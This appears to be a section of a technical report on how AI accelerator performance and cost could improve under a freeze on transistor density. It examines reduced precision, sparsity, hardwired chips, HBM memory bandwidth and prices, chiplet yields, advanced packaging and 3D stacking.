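Fuchs and Wentzlaff explained the wall by treating a program as a graph in which each operation points to the ones that need its result. A designer can simplify the hardware, split the work among parallel units, or fuse several operations into one circuit, but each method has a limit. Parallel units cannot finish faster than the longest chain of dependent operations. The extreme case of fusing is a table of every possible answer. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers this way takes 65,536 entries, but two 32-bit numbers would need 2⁶⁴. In their simulations of 16 programs on nodes from 45 nm to 5 nm, parallel units brought most of the speedup and better transistors most of the energy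 savings. Parallel units also need more transistors, so both of these gains run out when the number and quality of transistors are fixed. In their summary for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, they wrote that "optimization gains are non-recurring", because designers cannot discover the same improvement twice.

Later AI chips match the prediction where the calculation stayed the same. From the V100 to the H100, Nvidia's 16-bit rate rose slightly less than better transistors alone would predict, a specialisation return of 0.93. The prediction was less accurate for delivered speed. The 5 nm node should have made the H100 about 1.3 times as fast as the A100 on language models, but it was 6.7 times as fast on BERT. Shorter numbers, design and software account for the remaining gain of roughly fivefold. Unlike Bitcoin's fixed formula, AI calculations keep changing as researchers adapt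 them to the hardware. Further gains during a freeze would depend on how many such changes remain.

### Shorter numbers and skipped zeros

Nvidia can halve its 4-bit numbers only twice more before it reaches the minimum of one bit. If each halving doubles the peak rate, as the step from 8 bits to 4 did, the two together will quadruple it. In principle they could raise it 16-fold, because multiplier circuits shrink with the square of the number's length. Work limited by memory speed can gain at most fourfold, because halving a number's length only halves the bytes to be moved.

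Loss of accuracy will probably keep most models from reaching that floor. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two, so rounding errors grow quickly as numbers get shorter. Engineers can keep longer numbers where errors hurt most. The HC1, a chip from the Canadian startup Taalas, stores a language model in a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit formats, according to beAroundHere's *Taalas Develops ASIC Chip Running Llama 3.1 at 17,000 Tokens Per Second*. Training needs longer numbers than running a finished model, because it adds up many tiny corrections that coarse rounding would erase.

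Sparsity has more room to improve, at least in theory. Nvidia's version at most doubles the rate, while researchers have pruned some neural networks to between 10 and 30% of their original weights, which would cut the arithmetic 3 to 10-fold. But the chip must also store the position of each remaining weight. If each weight takes 4 bits and its position another 4, a model pruned to 30% of its weights needs 2.4 bits per original weight instead of 4, a 1.7-fold saving. With 1-bit weights and the same 4-bit positions, the pruned model would need 1.5 bits per original weight, more than the 1 bit of the unpruned model. The gains from low precision and sparsity therefore can't simply be multiplied together.

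Neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells, take sparsity further. Patel and Singh explain that the chips' artificial neurons use energy only when they fire, and that most are silent at any moment. Intel's Hala Point, which Sandia National Laboratories received in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 chips. China's Darwin Monkey has over two billion and draws about 2,000 watts, little more than two of the largest GPUs draw. Neuron counts and wattages do not measure how fast or cheaply such a machine would run a language model.

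### Keeping the whole model on the chip

Cerebras, an American chipmaker, makes one processor from an entire wafer, which avoids the repeated fetching of weights that slows text generation on a GPU. Its WSE-3 is 57 times the size of an H100, with 4 trillion transistors and 44 GB of on-chip memory. Cerebras claimed 1,800 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and 450 for the 70-billion-parameter version. In *28th August 2024*, Willison (2024) reported 1,833 tokens a second from the company's public demonstration.

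The wafer serves each user quickly, but not necessarily at low cost, because it has about as many transistors as 50 H100s. On-chip memory normally uses six transistors per bit, so the wafer's 44 GB takes about 2.1 trillion transistors, over half of its total. At 16 bits per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model would need four wafers. These chips can at least run any model that fits, but a freeze would affect them more than most chips, because the amount of memory they can hold per square millimetre depends directly on transistor density. In March 2026 Nvidia unveiled a system built on technology from Groq, whose chips also hold models in on-chip memory, according to Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities*.

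### Building the model into the silicon

*Exstill* (2026) describes a chip that fixes a model's architecture, meaning its sequence of calculations, in silicon but loads the weights, so a new model with the same architecture doesn't need a new chip. It is designed for small models that support a large one, for example by drafting text or screening requests. These models change every few months, but their jobs stay the same. The drawback is that the chip couldn't run new architectures, which researchers are still inventing.

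Taalas goes further and wires in the weights as well. Its HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B. Taalas says the chip has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, is made on a 6 nm process, and generates over 17,000 tokens a second for each user, about nine times the Cerebras figure. Taalas measured the speed itself and also ran the Nvidia B200 tests it uses for comparison. The principle is sound, because wiring in the weights avoids having to read them from memory. Eight billion weights at 3 bits each fill 3 GB, and reading them 17,000 times a second would take 51 trillion bytes a second, far beyond the memory bandwidth of any single GPU. Wiring also saves space. The HC1 has fewer than seven transistors per weight, including those for the arithmetic, whereas just storing a 3-bit weight in ordinary on-chip memory would take 18.

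The cost claims are weaker. The technology news site CNX Software (2026) repeats the claim that the chip costs a twentieth as much to build as the Cerebras one and uses a tenth of the power. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts the chip's cost at $0.0075 per million tokens, about a thirteenth of the $0.10 that Cerebras charged in February 2026. But that compares one company's estimated cost with another's selling price, which has to cover margins and idle time.

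Changing the model means making a new chip, which takes about two months, according to the Russian report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). Owners can adjust the model slightly by loading small sets of extra weights. If an owner replaces a wired chip every year but would have kept a competing chip for five years, a 20-fold advantage in building cost falls to fourfold. Wired chips cannot train models, because training changes the weights at every step, so they would reduce the cost of running an existing AI system but not the cost of creating one.

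Another obstacle is the size of the largest models, which have around a trillion parameters and would fill 125 HC1s, according to Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon*. The article also reports that Taalas reached 12,000 tokens a second with DeepSeek's R1 on 30 chips, a result that The Kaitchup labels a simulation. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so each chip would have to hold 22 billion, nearly three times as many as the HC1 does. By the density estimates in *Defying Moore*, moving from 7 nm (close to the HC1's 6 nm) to 3 nm would provide about that increase. A freeze at today's best node would allow that gain only once.

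Making a separate chip for each model also requires new photomasks, the patterned plates through which a lithography machine projects each layer. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes storing the weights in the paths of the metal wires, which would cut mask costs 112-fold. The designers claim 5,555 times the throughput of an H100 and 1,047 times its energy efficiency. These figures are so large because they compare a chip built for one model with a GPU that can run any, and they have not yet been tested in a working data centre.

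The chipmaker AMD bought Taalas in November 2026 for up to $2.9 billion, about half of it conditional. AMD (2026) plans to combine Taalas's technology with its GPUs, but has not said in which products or when.

### What could improve again and again

Most of these gains happen once. A company can halve the number of bits it uses for each value twice more, remove a GPU's surplus circuits, or stop fetching weights from memory, but it can't keep repeating those savings. A chip with next year's model wired into it would have the same advantage over a GPU as one built for this year's model.

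The gains that could be repeated come from chip designers and AI researchers adapting to each other's work, for example when a new kind of model suits the hardware better or a new chip suits the latest models. These gains reach the market slowly because it takes about 18 months to go from a finished design description to a working chip, according to *Defying Moore*. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review expects future improvement to depend on tailoring hardware to applications, which it says will require cheaper ways to change part of a chip without redesigning all of it.

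Nvidia's record gives a rough size for the repeatable gains from chip design. They were about zero from the V100 to the H100. From the H100 to the B200, each die's 8-bit speed rose 25%, or 12% a year. At zero to 12% a year, the gain over a decade would be at most threefold. Peak rates don't include improvements in how much of a chip's speed programs can use, which account for all of Galileo's win over the A100. Those improvements are limited too, because programs can't use more than 100% of a chip's peak rate.

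## How far can faster stacked memory raise performance?

Faster memory shortens the time a chip's arithmetic units spend waiting for data, so the gain depends on how much of the running time they spend waiting. A freeze on logic transistors would not stop memory makers from improving their chips.

### How a memory stack works

AI chips keep most of their data in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as an electric charge. In an ordinary server, the DRAM sits on separate modules, each of which exchanges data with the processor over 64 wires. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead stacks up to 16 thinned DRAM dies and joins them with metal columns that run vertically through the silicon. A base die at the bottom passes data between the stack and the processor. The stack sits within millimetres of the processor on a shared layer of very fine wiring, which has room for 1,024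 data connections per stack, or 2,048 in the newest generation, HBM4.

A stack's bandwidth is the number of connections multiplied by the speed of each. At 8 gigabits a second per connection, an HBM4 stack delivers about 2,000 gigabytes a second. Short wires also save energy. In a rough comparison by Ma and Patterson, an HBM4 stack moves 1,638 gigabytes a second on 40 watts, while a standard server module moves 51 gigabytes a second on 12 watts. That is about 3 picojoules per bit for the stack and 29 for the module.

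### Tokens per second

Rereading the weights for every token limits how fast a chip can write for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights.

A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 GB, and generating each token requires reading all the weights once. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes (TB) a second, so each pass takes 21 milliseconds and the user gets at most 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token, about 140 billion operations, would take only 0.07 milliseconds at the H100's peak 8-bit rate without sparsity. Nvidia lists 19.2 TB a second for Rubin, its 2026 chip, which raises the limit to 274 tokens a second. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, the company had advertised 22 TB a second until September, and that would have allowed 314.

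Real chips fall short of this limit, and faster memory widens the shortfall. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, ran three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia chips, serving one user at a time. On one model, the slowest chip, the L4, reached 81% of the speed its bandwidth allowed, while the H100 reached 27%. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but ran that model only about four times as fast. Chen attributes this to the time the server's ordinary processor takes to launch each small step of the calculation. Recording the steps and replaying them as one made the H100 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times. The H100 still stayed well under half of its limit, so launch delays can't fully explain the gap. Larger models should come closer to the limit because each step reads more data.

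### Many users and many experts

Operators rarely run a large model for one user. Users who share a chip also share each reading of the weights, but not their stores of intermediate results, known as caches. With N users, W for the size of the weights, K for one user's cache and B for the bandwidth,

time per step = (W + N × K) ÷ B,

and each step produces N tokens. *TileLens* (2026) points to the resulting limit: every added user takes up memory, so capacity caps the gain from sharing. Suppose each cache takes 2 GB and the operator fills the memory completely.

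| Hardware | Memory per chip | Users | Tokens a second per user | Tokens a second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 80 GB | 5 | 42 | 210 |
| Two H100s sharing the model | 80 GB | 45 | 42 | 940 |
| One Rubin | 288 GB | 109 | 67 | 7,300 |
| One Rubin with less memory | 192 GB | 61 | 100 | 6,100 |

The single H100 performs poorly because the model's weights fill almost all of its memory, leaving little room for users' data. The fairer comparison is with the pair of H100s. Rubin produces nearly eight times as many tokens per chip as the pair, with 5.7 times the bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory capacity per chip. This calculation leaves out delays between chips. Memory is still the limit, because serving 109 users would take Rubin about 1,000 trillion operations a second, half of what even an H100 can do.

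Most recent large models are mixtures of experts, which split their weights into many blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Suppose such a model has 700 GB of weights and each token uses a random tenth of them. Serving one user then takes 70 GB of reads per token, the same as for the 70 GB model, though the operator needs at least nine H100s or three Rubins to hold the weights. Serving several users at once saves less than it did with the 70 GB model, because different users' tokens need different experts. A step that serves N users reads a fraction 1 − 0.9ᴺ of the weights. With ten users that is 65%, or 46 GB per token, compared with 7 GB for the 70 GB model. With fifty users it is 14 GB per token, ten times as much as the 70 GB model needs. Ma and Patterson expect mixtures of experts to increase the demand for memory and communication, even though they save arithmetic.

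Splitting a model's weights across many chips can also speed up output for a single user, because the chips' bandwidths add up, but the chips must then synchronize at every step. *LIMINAL* (2025), an analysis of these limits, concludes that current and imminent hardware could sustain 1,000 to 2,500 tokens a second on the best models, and that reaching 10,000 would also require new algorithms.

### Six generations and the next

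Ma and Patterson list the maximum specifications of each generation.

| Generation | Year | Connections | Gigabits a second per connection | Gigabytes a second per stack | Dies per stack | Gigabytes per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12 | 24 |
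| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 |

Bandwidth and capacity per stack both grew 16-fold in 13 years, or about 24% a year. Nvidia also raised the number of stacks per chip from four on the V100 to eight on Rubin.

Energy per bit has to fall about as fast as bandwidth rises, or the memory will overheat the package. It did between 2019 and 2023, if figures from Siemens (2026), which sells chip-design software, are right that HBM3E has 2.7 times the bandwidth of HBM2E and 2.5 times the performance per watt. The HBM4 standard lets makers run the data connections at 0.7 to 0.9 volts, according to the announcement on Business Wire. Switching energy varies with the square of the voltage, so the lowest setting uses about 40% less than the highest. At 3 picojoules per bit, Rubin's memory would draw about 470 watts at full speed. Eight times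 the bandwidth at the same energy per bit would take nearly four kilowatts.

The next generation, HBM4E, could reach 14 to 16 gigabits a second per connection, or 3.6 to 4.1 TB a second per stack, according to *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm. If HBM4E is late and Nvidia has to use improved HBM4 in Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin, TrendForce expects 11 to 12 gigabits a second per connection.

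Another route is high-bandwidth flash, first proposed by SanDisk, which stacks the kind of memory found in solid-state drives. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack would hold 512 GB and match the read speed of one of the slower HBM4 stacks, while using up to twice the power. Flash wears out when rewritten often, so it could hold weights but not users' caches. It also delivers data in blocks of about 4,000 bytes, which wastes bandwidth when a program needs only part of a block. Flash would best suit giant mixture-of-experts models, which need room for many weights that aren't used for any given token.

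### What faster memory is worth

In the speedup formula from *Defying Moore*, faster memory shortens only the part of the running time spent waiting for bandwidth. If that part is 26%, the article's figure for language models, doubling the bandwidth makes the program 1/(0.74 + 0.13) = 1.15 times as fast. If it is 90%, the speedup is 1/(0.10 + 0.45) = 1.8. A second doubling gives smaller further speedups of 1.08 and 1.7, because waiting now takes up a smaller share of the time. If bandwidth kept growing at its past rate of about eightfold per decade, better memory alone would make the 26% program 1.3 times as fast after ten years and the 90% program 4.7 times as fast, or roughly 3% and 17% a year.

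Where a workload falls in this range depends mainly on whether the model is reading or writing. For the language model Qwen3, *FengHuang* (2025) found that writing takes about 100 times as many bytes per operation as reading a prompt. Faster memory therefore cuts the cost of running a model more than the cost of training it on existing text, which resembles reading. Faster memory helps training more when the model learns from answers it generates.

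### Would a freeze reach memory?

Memory makers have their own process generations, which do not follow those of logic chips. SK hynix, the largest HBM maker, is moving its ordinary DRAM to a process called 1c, the sixth generation of the "10-nanometre class", according to 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*. A cap on the density of logic would not stop the move. A freeze that covered memory would need a separate limit, because a DRAM cell needs only one transistor and a capacitor per bit, while the on-chip memory in logic chips needs six transistors.

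A freeze on memory density would give up less than 15% a year in capacity per die, because DRAM scaling has already slowed. Ma and Patterson point out that DRAM dies are taking more than ten years to grow fourfold in capacity from the 8 gigabits of 2014, while earlier fourfold gains took three to six years.

Base dies are logic chips, so a freeze on logic would cover them, but makers could still move them to any process up to the densest in use when the freeze began. HBM4E lets customers adapt the base die to their own chips, and Micron has arranged for TSMC to make its version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*.

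Even under a freeze on both logic and memory, makers could still add dies to each stack, widen the interface further, or place more stacks beside each processor. Capacity per stack grew 16-fold, with taller stacks and denser dies each contributing a factor of four. The 16-fold growth in bandwidth came from making connections eight times as fast, partly thanks to better transistors, and doubling their number.

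These methods do much less to lower cost. A denser die gets more bits from the same wafer, but a stack with twice as many dies uses twice as much wafer. Taller stacks spread the cost of the base die over more memory. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports a TrendForce estimate that an eight-die stack costs 10 to 20% more per gigabyte than a twelve-die one. But taller stacks are also harder to make. By Ma and Patterson's figures, HBM became 35% more expensive per gigabyte, and per unit of bandwidth, between 2023 and 2025, while the price per gigabyte of standard DDR4 memory fell by nearly half between 2022 and 2025. With both densities frozen, bandwidth per chip could keep rising for years while the price of a gigabyte hardly fell.

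### Price and shortage

Memory is already the most expensive part of an AI chip to produce. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the HBM at $2,900 and the logic dies at less than 15% of the total. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, though the 2025 figure could be anywhere from 54% to 73%. Memory also limits production. In 2025 these four companies used over 90% of the world's HBM and of its main type of advanced packaging, by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies, so Epoch AI concludes that memory and packaging were the main bottlenecks. A freeze on logic would therefore restrict the least scarce of these inputs.

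HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers, and demand from AI servers has outrun the supply of both. Samsung's memory chips sold for 3.7 times the previous year's average price in the first nine months of 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*. HBM prices lagged behind because buyers had begun negotiating their 2026 contracts in May 2025, when they still had more bargaining power than suppliers (TrendForce, *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*, 2025). TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* reports that the average HBM price fell slightly in 2026.

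TrendForce forecasts that the average HBM price will rise 121% with the 2027 contracts, partly because buyers are moving to the more expensive HBM4, according to The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027*. Samsung reportedly asked for more than $4 per gigabit of HBM4 ($32 per gigabyte), about three times the price of its HBM3E, though final prices may be lower.

If the price of its memory rose by 121%, a B200 would cost $3,500 more to produce, and Epoch AI's estimate of an 80% margin implies that the chip sells for about $32,000. If Nvidia added just the $3,500 to the price, the price would rise by 11%, undoing about five months of progress in performance per dollar at 30% a year. If it kept its 80% margin, the price would rise by 55%, undoing about 20 months. The first case looks closer to what buyers face, since TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike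 Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) cites a plan to raise server prices by more than 15% in early 2027. Part of the 121% reflects better memory, so the rise for an unchanged chip should be smaller.

The damage to whole data centres could be greater, because they also buy ordinary memory and storage. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that all memory will take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure seems too high. TrendForce expects total spending to grow by 50%, so the companies would have to spend about 9% less on everything else, including buildings, power and processors, during an AI boom.

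Chip designers can ease the shortage by using shorter stacks. A stack's bandwidth comes from its connections, so removing dies lowers capacity but can leave bandwidth unchanged. In the earlier example, cutting Rubin's memory from 288 to 192 GB reduced its output by only 16%. The same supply of memory dies would equip 1.5 times as many chips and produce about 26% more tokens in total, if the other parts were available. Nvidia is considering shorter stacks for Rubin Ultra. TrendForce lists versions with eight dies per stack instead of twelve, and Tom's Hardware reports tests with as little as 192 GB, compared with 1 TB in a version Nvidia had shown.

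Forecasters disagree about how long the shortage will last. The bank BNP Paribas expects supply and demand to nearly balance by mid-2027, after which prices could fall, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts*. SK hynix's chief executive, whose company gains from the shortage, expects it to last through 2030.

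## What do chiplets and stacked logic add, and at what cost?

Besides getting around the reticle limit, chiplets waste less silicon than one large die, because a smaller share of them contains a defect.

### Why small dies are cheaper

A speck of dust or a flaw in processing can ruin the whole die it lands on. The yield, Y, is the share of dies that work. If defects land at random,

Y = exp(−A × D),

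where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an 800 mm² die has a yield of 45% and a 200 mm² die a yield of 82%. The table shows how much wafer a maker must process at that defect density to get 800 mm² of working silicon.

| Dies | Area of each (mm²) | Yield | Wafer area needed (mm²) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 45% | 1,780 | none |
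| 2 | 400 | 67% | 1,190 | 33% |
| 4 | 200 | 82% | 980 | 45% |
| 8 | 100 | 90% | 880 | 50% |
| 16 | 50 | 95% | 840 | 53% |
| No defects at all | any | 100% | 800 | 55% |

Four chiplets already capture 45 of the 55 percentage points available, so a maker can make this saving only once.

The real saving is smaller. Chiplets need extra circuits to exchange data, which Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, put at about 10% of the area. With that overhead, four chiplets save 38% instead of 45%. Defects also tend to cluster, so more dies escape them than the formula predicts. Feng and Ma therefore use

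Y = (1 + A × D / c)^(−c),

where a smaller c means more clustering. If c is 3, the large die's yield rises to 49% and the saving, before the extra circuits, falls to 40%. Designers can also include spare cores and switch off a faulty one, and *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) calculates an "effective yield" that allows for this. Spare cores help large dies most, because large dies have the most defects.

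A freeze would probably shrink chiplets' advantage further, because factories would run the same process for many years and learn to remove more of its defects. At half the defect density, the 800 mm² die has a yield of 67% and four chiplets save only 26%. The silicon would get cheaper with or without chiplets, but by no more than the 55% in the last row.

The saving is also small relative to an AI chip's total cost. Epoch AI estimates that the two logic dies in Nvidia's B200 cost $900, so cutting their cost by 45% would save about $400, or 6% of the chip's production cost.

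### What packaging costs

Epoch AI estimates that packaging a B200 costs $1,100, more than its logic dies, and that failed packages add about another $1,000. Nobody can recover the processor or the memory from a package that fails. Graening, Talukdar and colleagues (2025), in *CATCH*, an open-source cost model, express this by dividing the cost of everything in the package by the assembly yield:

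cost per working package = (dies + assembly + testing) ÷ assembly yield.

The B200's logic, memory and packaging cost $4,900. If failed assembly adds $1,000 to that, the assembly yield is about 83%, and Epoch AI's range of $420 to $1,700 implies yields of 92% to 74%. TSMC reports a yield of more than 98% for its largest current packages, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. At 98%, the loss would be $100 per B200. The two yield figures may cover different failures, and Epoch AI notes that yields were low early in the chip's production. Raising the yield from 83% to 98% would make the B200 about 14% cheaper to produce, but this gain too would happen only once.

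Yield is harder to maintain in packages with more parts, because every part must bond correctly. If each bond succeeds 99.5% of the time, a ten-part package such as the B200 (two logic dies and eight memory stacks) works 95% of the time. A 48-part package works only 79% of the time, and each failure wastes far more silicon.

Feng and Ma tested their model on AMD's processors, an early commercial success for chiplets. Splitting the design cut the cost of the dies by up to half, but packaging, which AMD's own comparison left out, made up 30% of the cost of the 16-core version. The savings depend on the process. At 5 nm, defects account for more than half the manufacturing cost of an 800 mm² chip, so splitting it can save a lot. At 14 nm, better yield saves at most 35%, while the packaging used for AI chips adds more than 50%. Even at 5 nm, going from three chiplets to five saves less than another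 10%.

Chiplets also add fixed costs, because each design needs its own photomasks. In Feng and Ma's example, an 800 mm² system at 5 nm becomes cheaper as two chiplets than as one chip only after about two million units. Using the same chiplet in several products spreads the fixed costs, and in one of their examples it cuts the cost of designing the largest product's chips by nearly three quarters. Makers can also use an older process for parts that gain little from a dense one, which saved more than 10% in another example. Reuse would be more valuable under a freeze, since chiplets would become obsolete more slowly.

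### Packages larger than the reticle limit

In a 2.5D package, the dies sit on an interposer, a shared wiring layer that also connects the processor to memory stacks. Its wires are much coarser than transistors, so manufacturers can build it on an old process. They can also extend it beyond the reticle limit, the 858 mm² that one lithography exposure can cover, for instance by linking neighbouring dies with small silicon bridges, as in the B200. The limit then applies only to the individual dies.

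TSMC (2026) announced in April that it was producing 5.5-reticle packages and planning much larger ones. The table combines its plans with details Tom's Hardware reported from the same event.

| Year | Size in reticles | Area (mm²) | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5 | 4,700 | up to 12 memory stacks |
| 2027 | 9.5 | 8,200 | 12 memory stacks of a later generation |
| 2028 | 14 | 12,000 | about 10 large compute dies, or 20 if stacked in pairs, and 20 memory stacks |
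| 2029 | more than 14 | more than 12,000 | 24 stacked compute dies and 24 memory stacks |
| 2029 | 40 | 34,000 | a system built on a whole wafer |

Packages are growing much faster than transistors are shrinking. The largest package would grow 2.5-fold between 2026 and 2028. TSMC's A14 process, due in 2028, will be only 20% denser than its current 2 nm process, and A13, due a year later, will take up 6% less area than A14.

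TSMC expects a top package in 2029 to have 48 times as many compute transistors as one from 2024. Using 24 dies instead of two accounts for a factor of 12, and moving from 7 nm to A14 accounts for a factor of four. Tom's Hardware points out that the best AI chips of 2024 already used a denser process than 7 nm, so the comparison overstates the gain. Tom's Hardware also expects the later package to cost about ten times as much. If so, transistors per dollar would rise nearly fivefold, which is roughly the gain from density. Without denser transistors, buyers would get 12 times as many transistors for about ten times the price.

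A larger package can still improve performance per dollar by shortening the links between dies. Signals travel millimetres between dies in a package but centimetres or metres between separate chips, so the package can fit more connections and use less energy per bit. If a training run spent 20% of its time waiting for data from other chips, larger packages would make it 1.11 times as fast by halving the wait, or 1.25 times as fast by removing it. Larger packages also need fewer circuit boards and network ports for the same number of dies, though Tom's Hardware expects a 14-reticle package to need unusual cooling and a much larger share of the motherboard.

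### Stacking one die on another

Stacking puts dies closer still. Manufacturers have usually joined stacked dies with solder bumps about 40 micrometres apart, or about 10 micrometres in the latest memory stacks. Hybrid bonding instead joins copper pads directly, without solder. According to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026), the manufacturer polishes both surfaces until their height varies by no more than about 0.2 nanometres, presses them together and heats them to between 200 and 300°C. The copper pads, which sit a few nanometres below the surface, then expand until they touch. A particle smaller than a micrometre can leave a gap across many pads.

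Halving the pitch, the distance from one pad to the next, fits four times as many connections in the same area and doesn't require smaller transistors. A pitch of 40 micrometres allows about 600 connections per square millimetre. TSMC reached 9 micrometres in 2023, which allows about 12,000, and 6 micrometres in 2025, which allows 28,000. Its target for 2029 is 4.5 micrometres, which would allow 49,000.

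The number of usable connections between stacked dies also depends on which way the dies face. If the upper die's wiring faces the back of the lower die, signals must cross the lower die through vertical metal columns, which take up space that transistors could use. Broadcom, which designs custom chips, gets about 1,500 signals per square millimetre this way and about 14,000 when the wiring layers face each other, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap outlines path from 6-micron pitches today*. At the higher density, a signal between dies behaves much like one within a die.

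Manufacturers can bond whole wafers or place dies one by one. Bonding whole wafers is faster and allows a much finer pitch, but it bonds some working dies to defective ones. With 800 mm² dies at 45% yield, only 20% of the pairs would work, compared with 67% for 200 mm² dies at 82% yield. Placing dies individually lets the maker test them first, but today's machines place only about 1,600 to 2,000 an hour.

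Companies have so far used hybrid bonding mainly to put processor cores on top of memory or on dies that handle data traffic. AMD does this with the compute dies of its MI300 AI chips, and Intel does it in a server processor. Broadcom is building Fujitsu's Monaka processor, which places 2 nm cores over 5 nm dies that hold cache, the fast memory a processor uses most. Broadcom and Fujitsu chose not to stack logic on logic, partly because of heat. TSMC plans to offer stacking of 2 nm logic on 2 nm logic by 2028, but it is unclear when customers will use it.

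### Twice the transistors, twice the silicon

As with memory, a stack of two logic dies has twice the transistors but also uses twice the wafer area. The cost per transistor rises slightly, because the maker also pays for bonding and for failed stacks. Suppose each die costs $450, about what a B200 logic die costs, bonding a pair costs $50, and 95% of the pairs work. A working pair then costs ($900 + $50) ÷ 0.95 = $1,000, or $500 per die, which is 11% more than an unstacked die.

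Shorter wires bring some benefit in return, but it is small if the design stays the same. Engineers can "fold" a chip by dividing one flat design between two layers, as Huawei does with its folded logic. *Ultra-Dense 3D Physical Design Unlocks New Architectural Design Points with Large Benefits* (Srimani, Radway and colleagues, 2023) reviewed earlier research, which found that folding halves the footprint, shortens the wires by about 20% and improves the product of energy and running time by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4. At the upper end, that could mean using 15% less energy and running 18% faster. A designer can fold a chip again, but there is less wire length left to cut.

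Stacking also makes chips harder to cool. A GPU that draws a kilowatt through 1,600 mm² of logic gives off about 60 watts per square centimetre. Two such layers stacked together give off about 125 watts per square centimetre, and four give off about 250. Heat leaves through the top of the package, so the bottom die's heat has to pass through the die above it. Power arrives from below, so the top die may not get enough.

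Designers can limit the heat by running each layer more slowly. Lowering both the clock rate and the voltage by 20% roughly halves the power of each layer, so two layers draw about as much power as one did at full speed and do 1.6 times the work. This improves energy efficiency by using more silicon, and it works equally well for dies placed side by side.

Whether the extra silicon is worth its cost depends on the workload. Suppose Nvidia added a second layer of logic to the B200, making arithmetic 1.6 times as fast and raising the chip's production cost by 22% ($900 for the layer and $500 for bonding and losses). A language-model program that spends 64% of its time on arithmetic would run 1.32 times as fast, according to the speedup formula in *Defying Moore*. Its performance per dollar would rise by 8% if Nvidia kept its percentage margin, and by about 26% if Nvidia added only the $1,400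 to the price. A program that spends 10% of its time on arithmetic and the rest waiting for memory would run only 4% faster. Its performance per dollar would fall by 15% at the same percentage margin and stay about the same if the price rose by only $1,400. Adding memory to match the logic would help, but memory is the most expensive part of the chip.

### Area bloating

*Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (Yu and Wentzlaff, 2026) models how much larger specialised chips would have to become to match past performance gains over the next eight process nodes, from 3 nm to a hypothetical "A1.8" (1.8 ångströms). Wentzlaff also co-wrote *The Accelerator Wall*. A chip's area would have to grow at least 78.4-fold and its manufacturing cost at least 117.4-fold, or about 1.7 times the area and 1.8 times the cost at each node. An 800 mm² chip at 3 nm would grow to about 63,000 mm² at A1.8,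 most of a standard 300 mm wafer.

These figures assume that designers keep using today's methods and that buyers expect gains like those of the past. The estimate covers a collection of benchmarks, so it is not a forecast for AI chips specifically. Performance per dollar could still rise even if cost rose 117-fold. If past gains meant doubling performance at every node, eight nodes would bring 256 times the performance, or a little over twice as much per dollar, which would be very slow progress over what would probably be two decades.

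The model also assumes that transistors keep shrinking, although more slowly. Under a freeze, a chip would need even more area for the same gains, because density improvements would no longer offset any of the growth.

Stacking can fit the extra area into a small footprint, but it does not reduce the manufacturing cost. Yu and Wentzlaff find that it multiplies the heat per unit of area, though for a limited number of layers the heat levels off and liquid cooling can keep all the silicon in use. This is more optimistic than the older "dark silicon" prediction that chips would have to leave many of their transistors switched off to avoid overheating. Yu and Wentzlaff propose architectural remedies, such as making accelerators slightly more general so that one block of silicon can do several jobs. They also expect buyers to replace chips more slowly, which would spread the purchase price over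 more work.

### Building layers on one wafer

Monolithic 3D integration avoids bonding by building each layer of transistors directly on top of the last, on the same wafer. The layers can have far more vertical connections than bonded dies do. But making ordinary silicon transistors takes temperatures that would damage the circuits below, so the upper layers need other materials.

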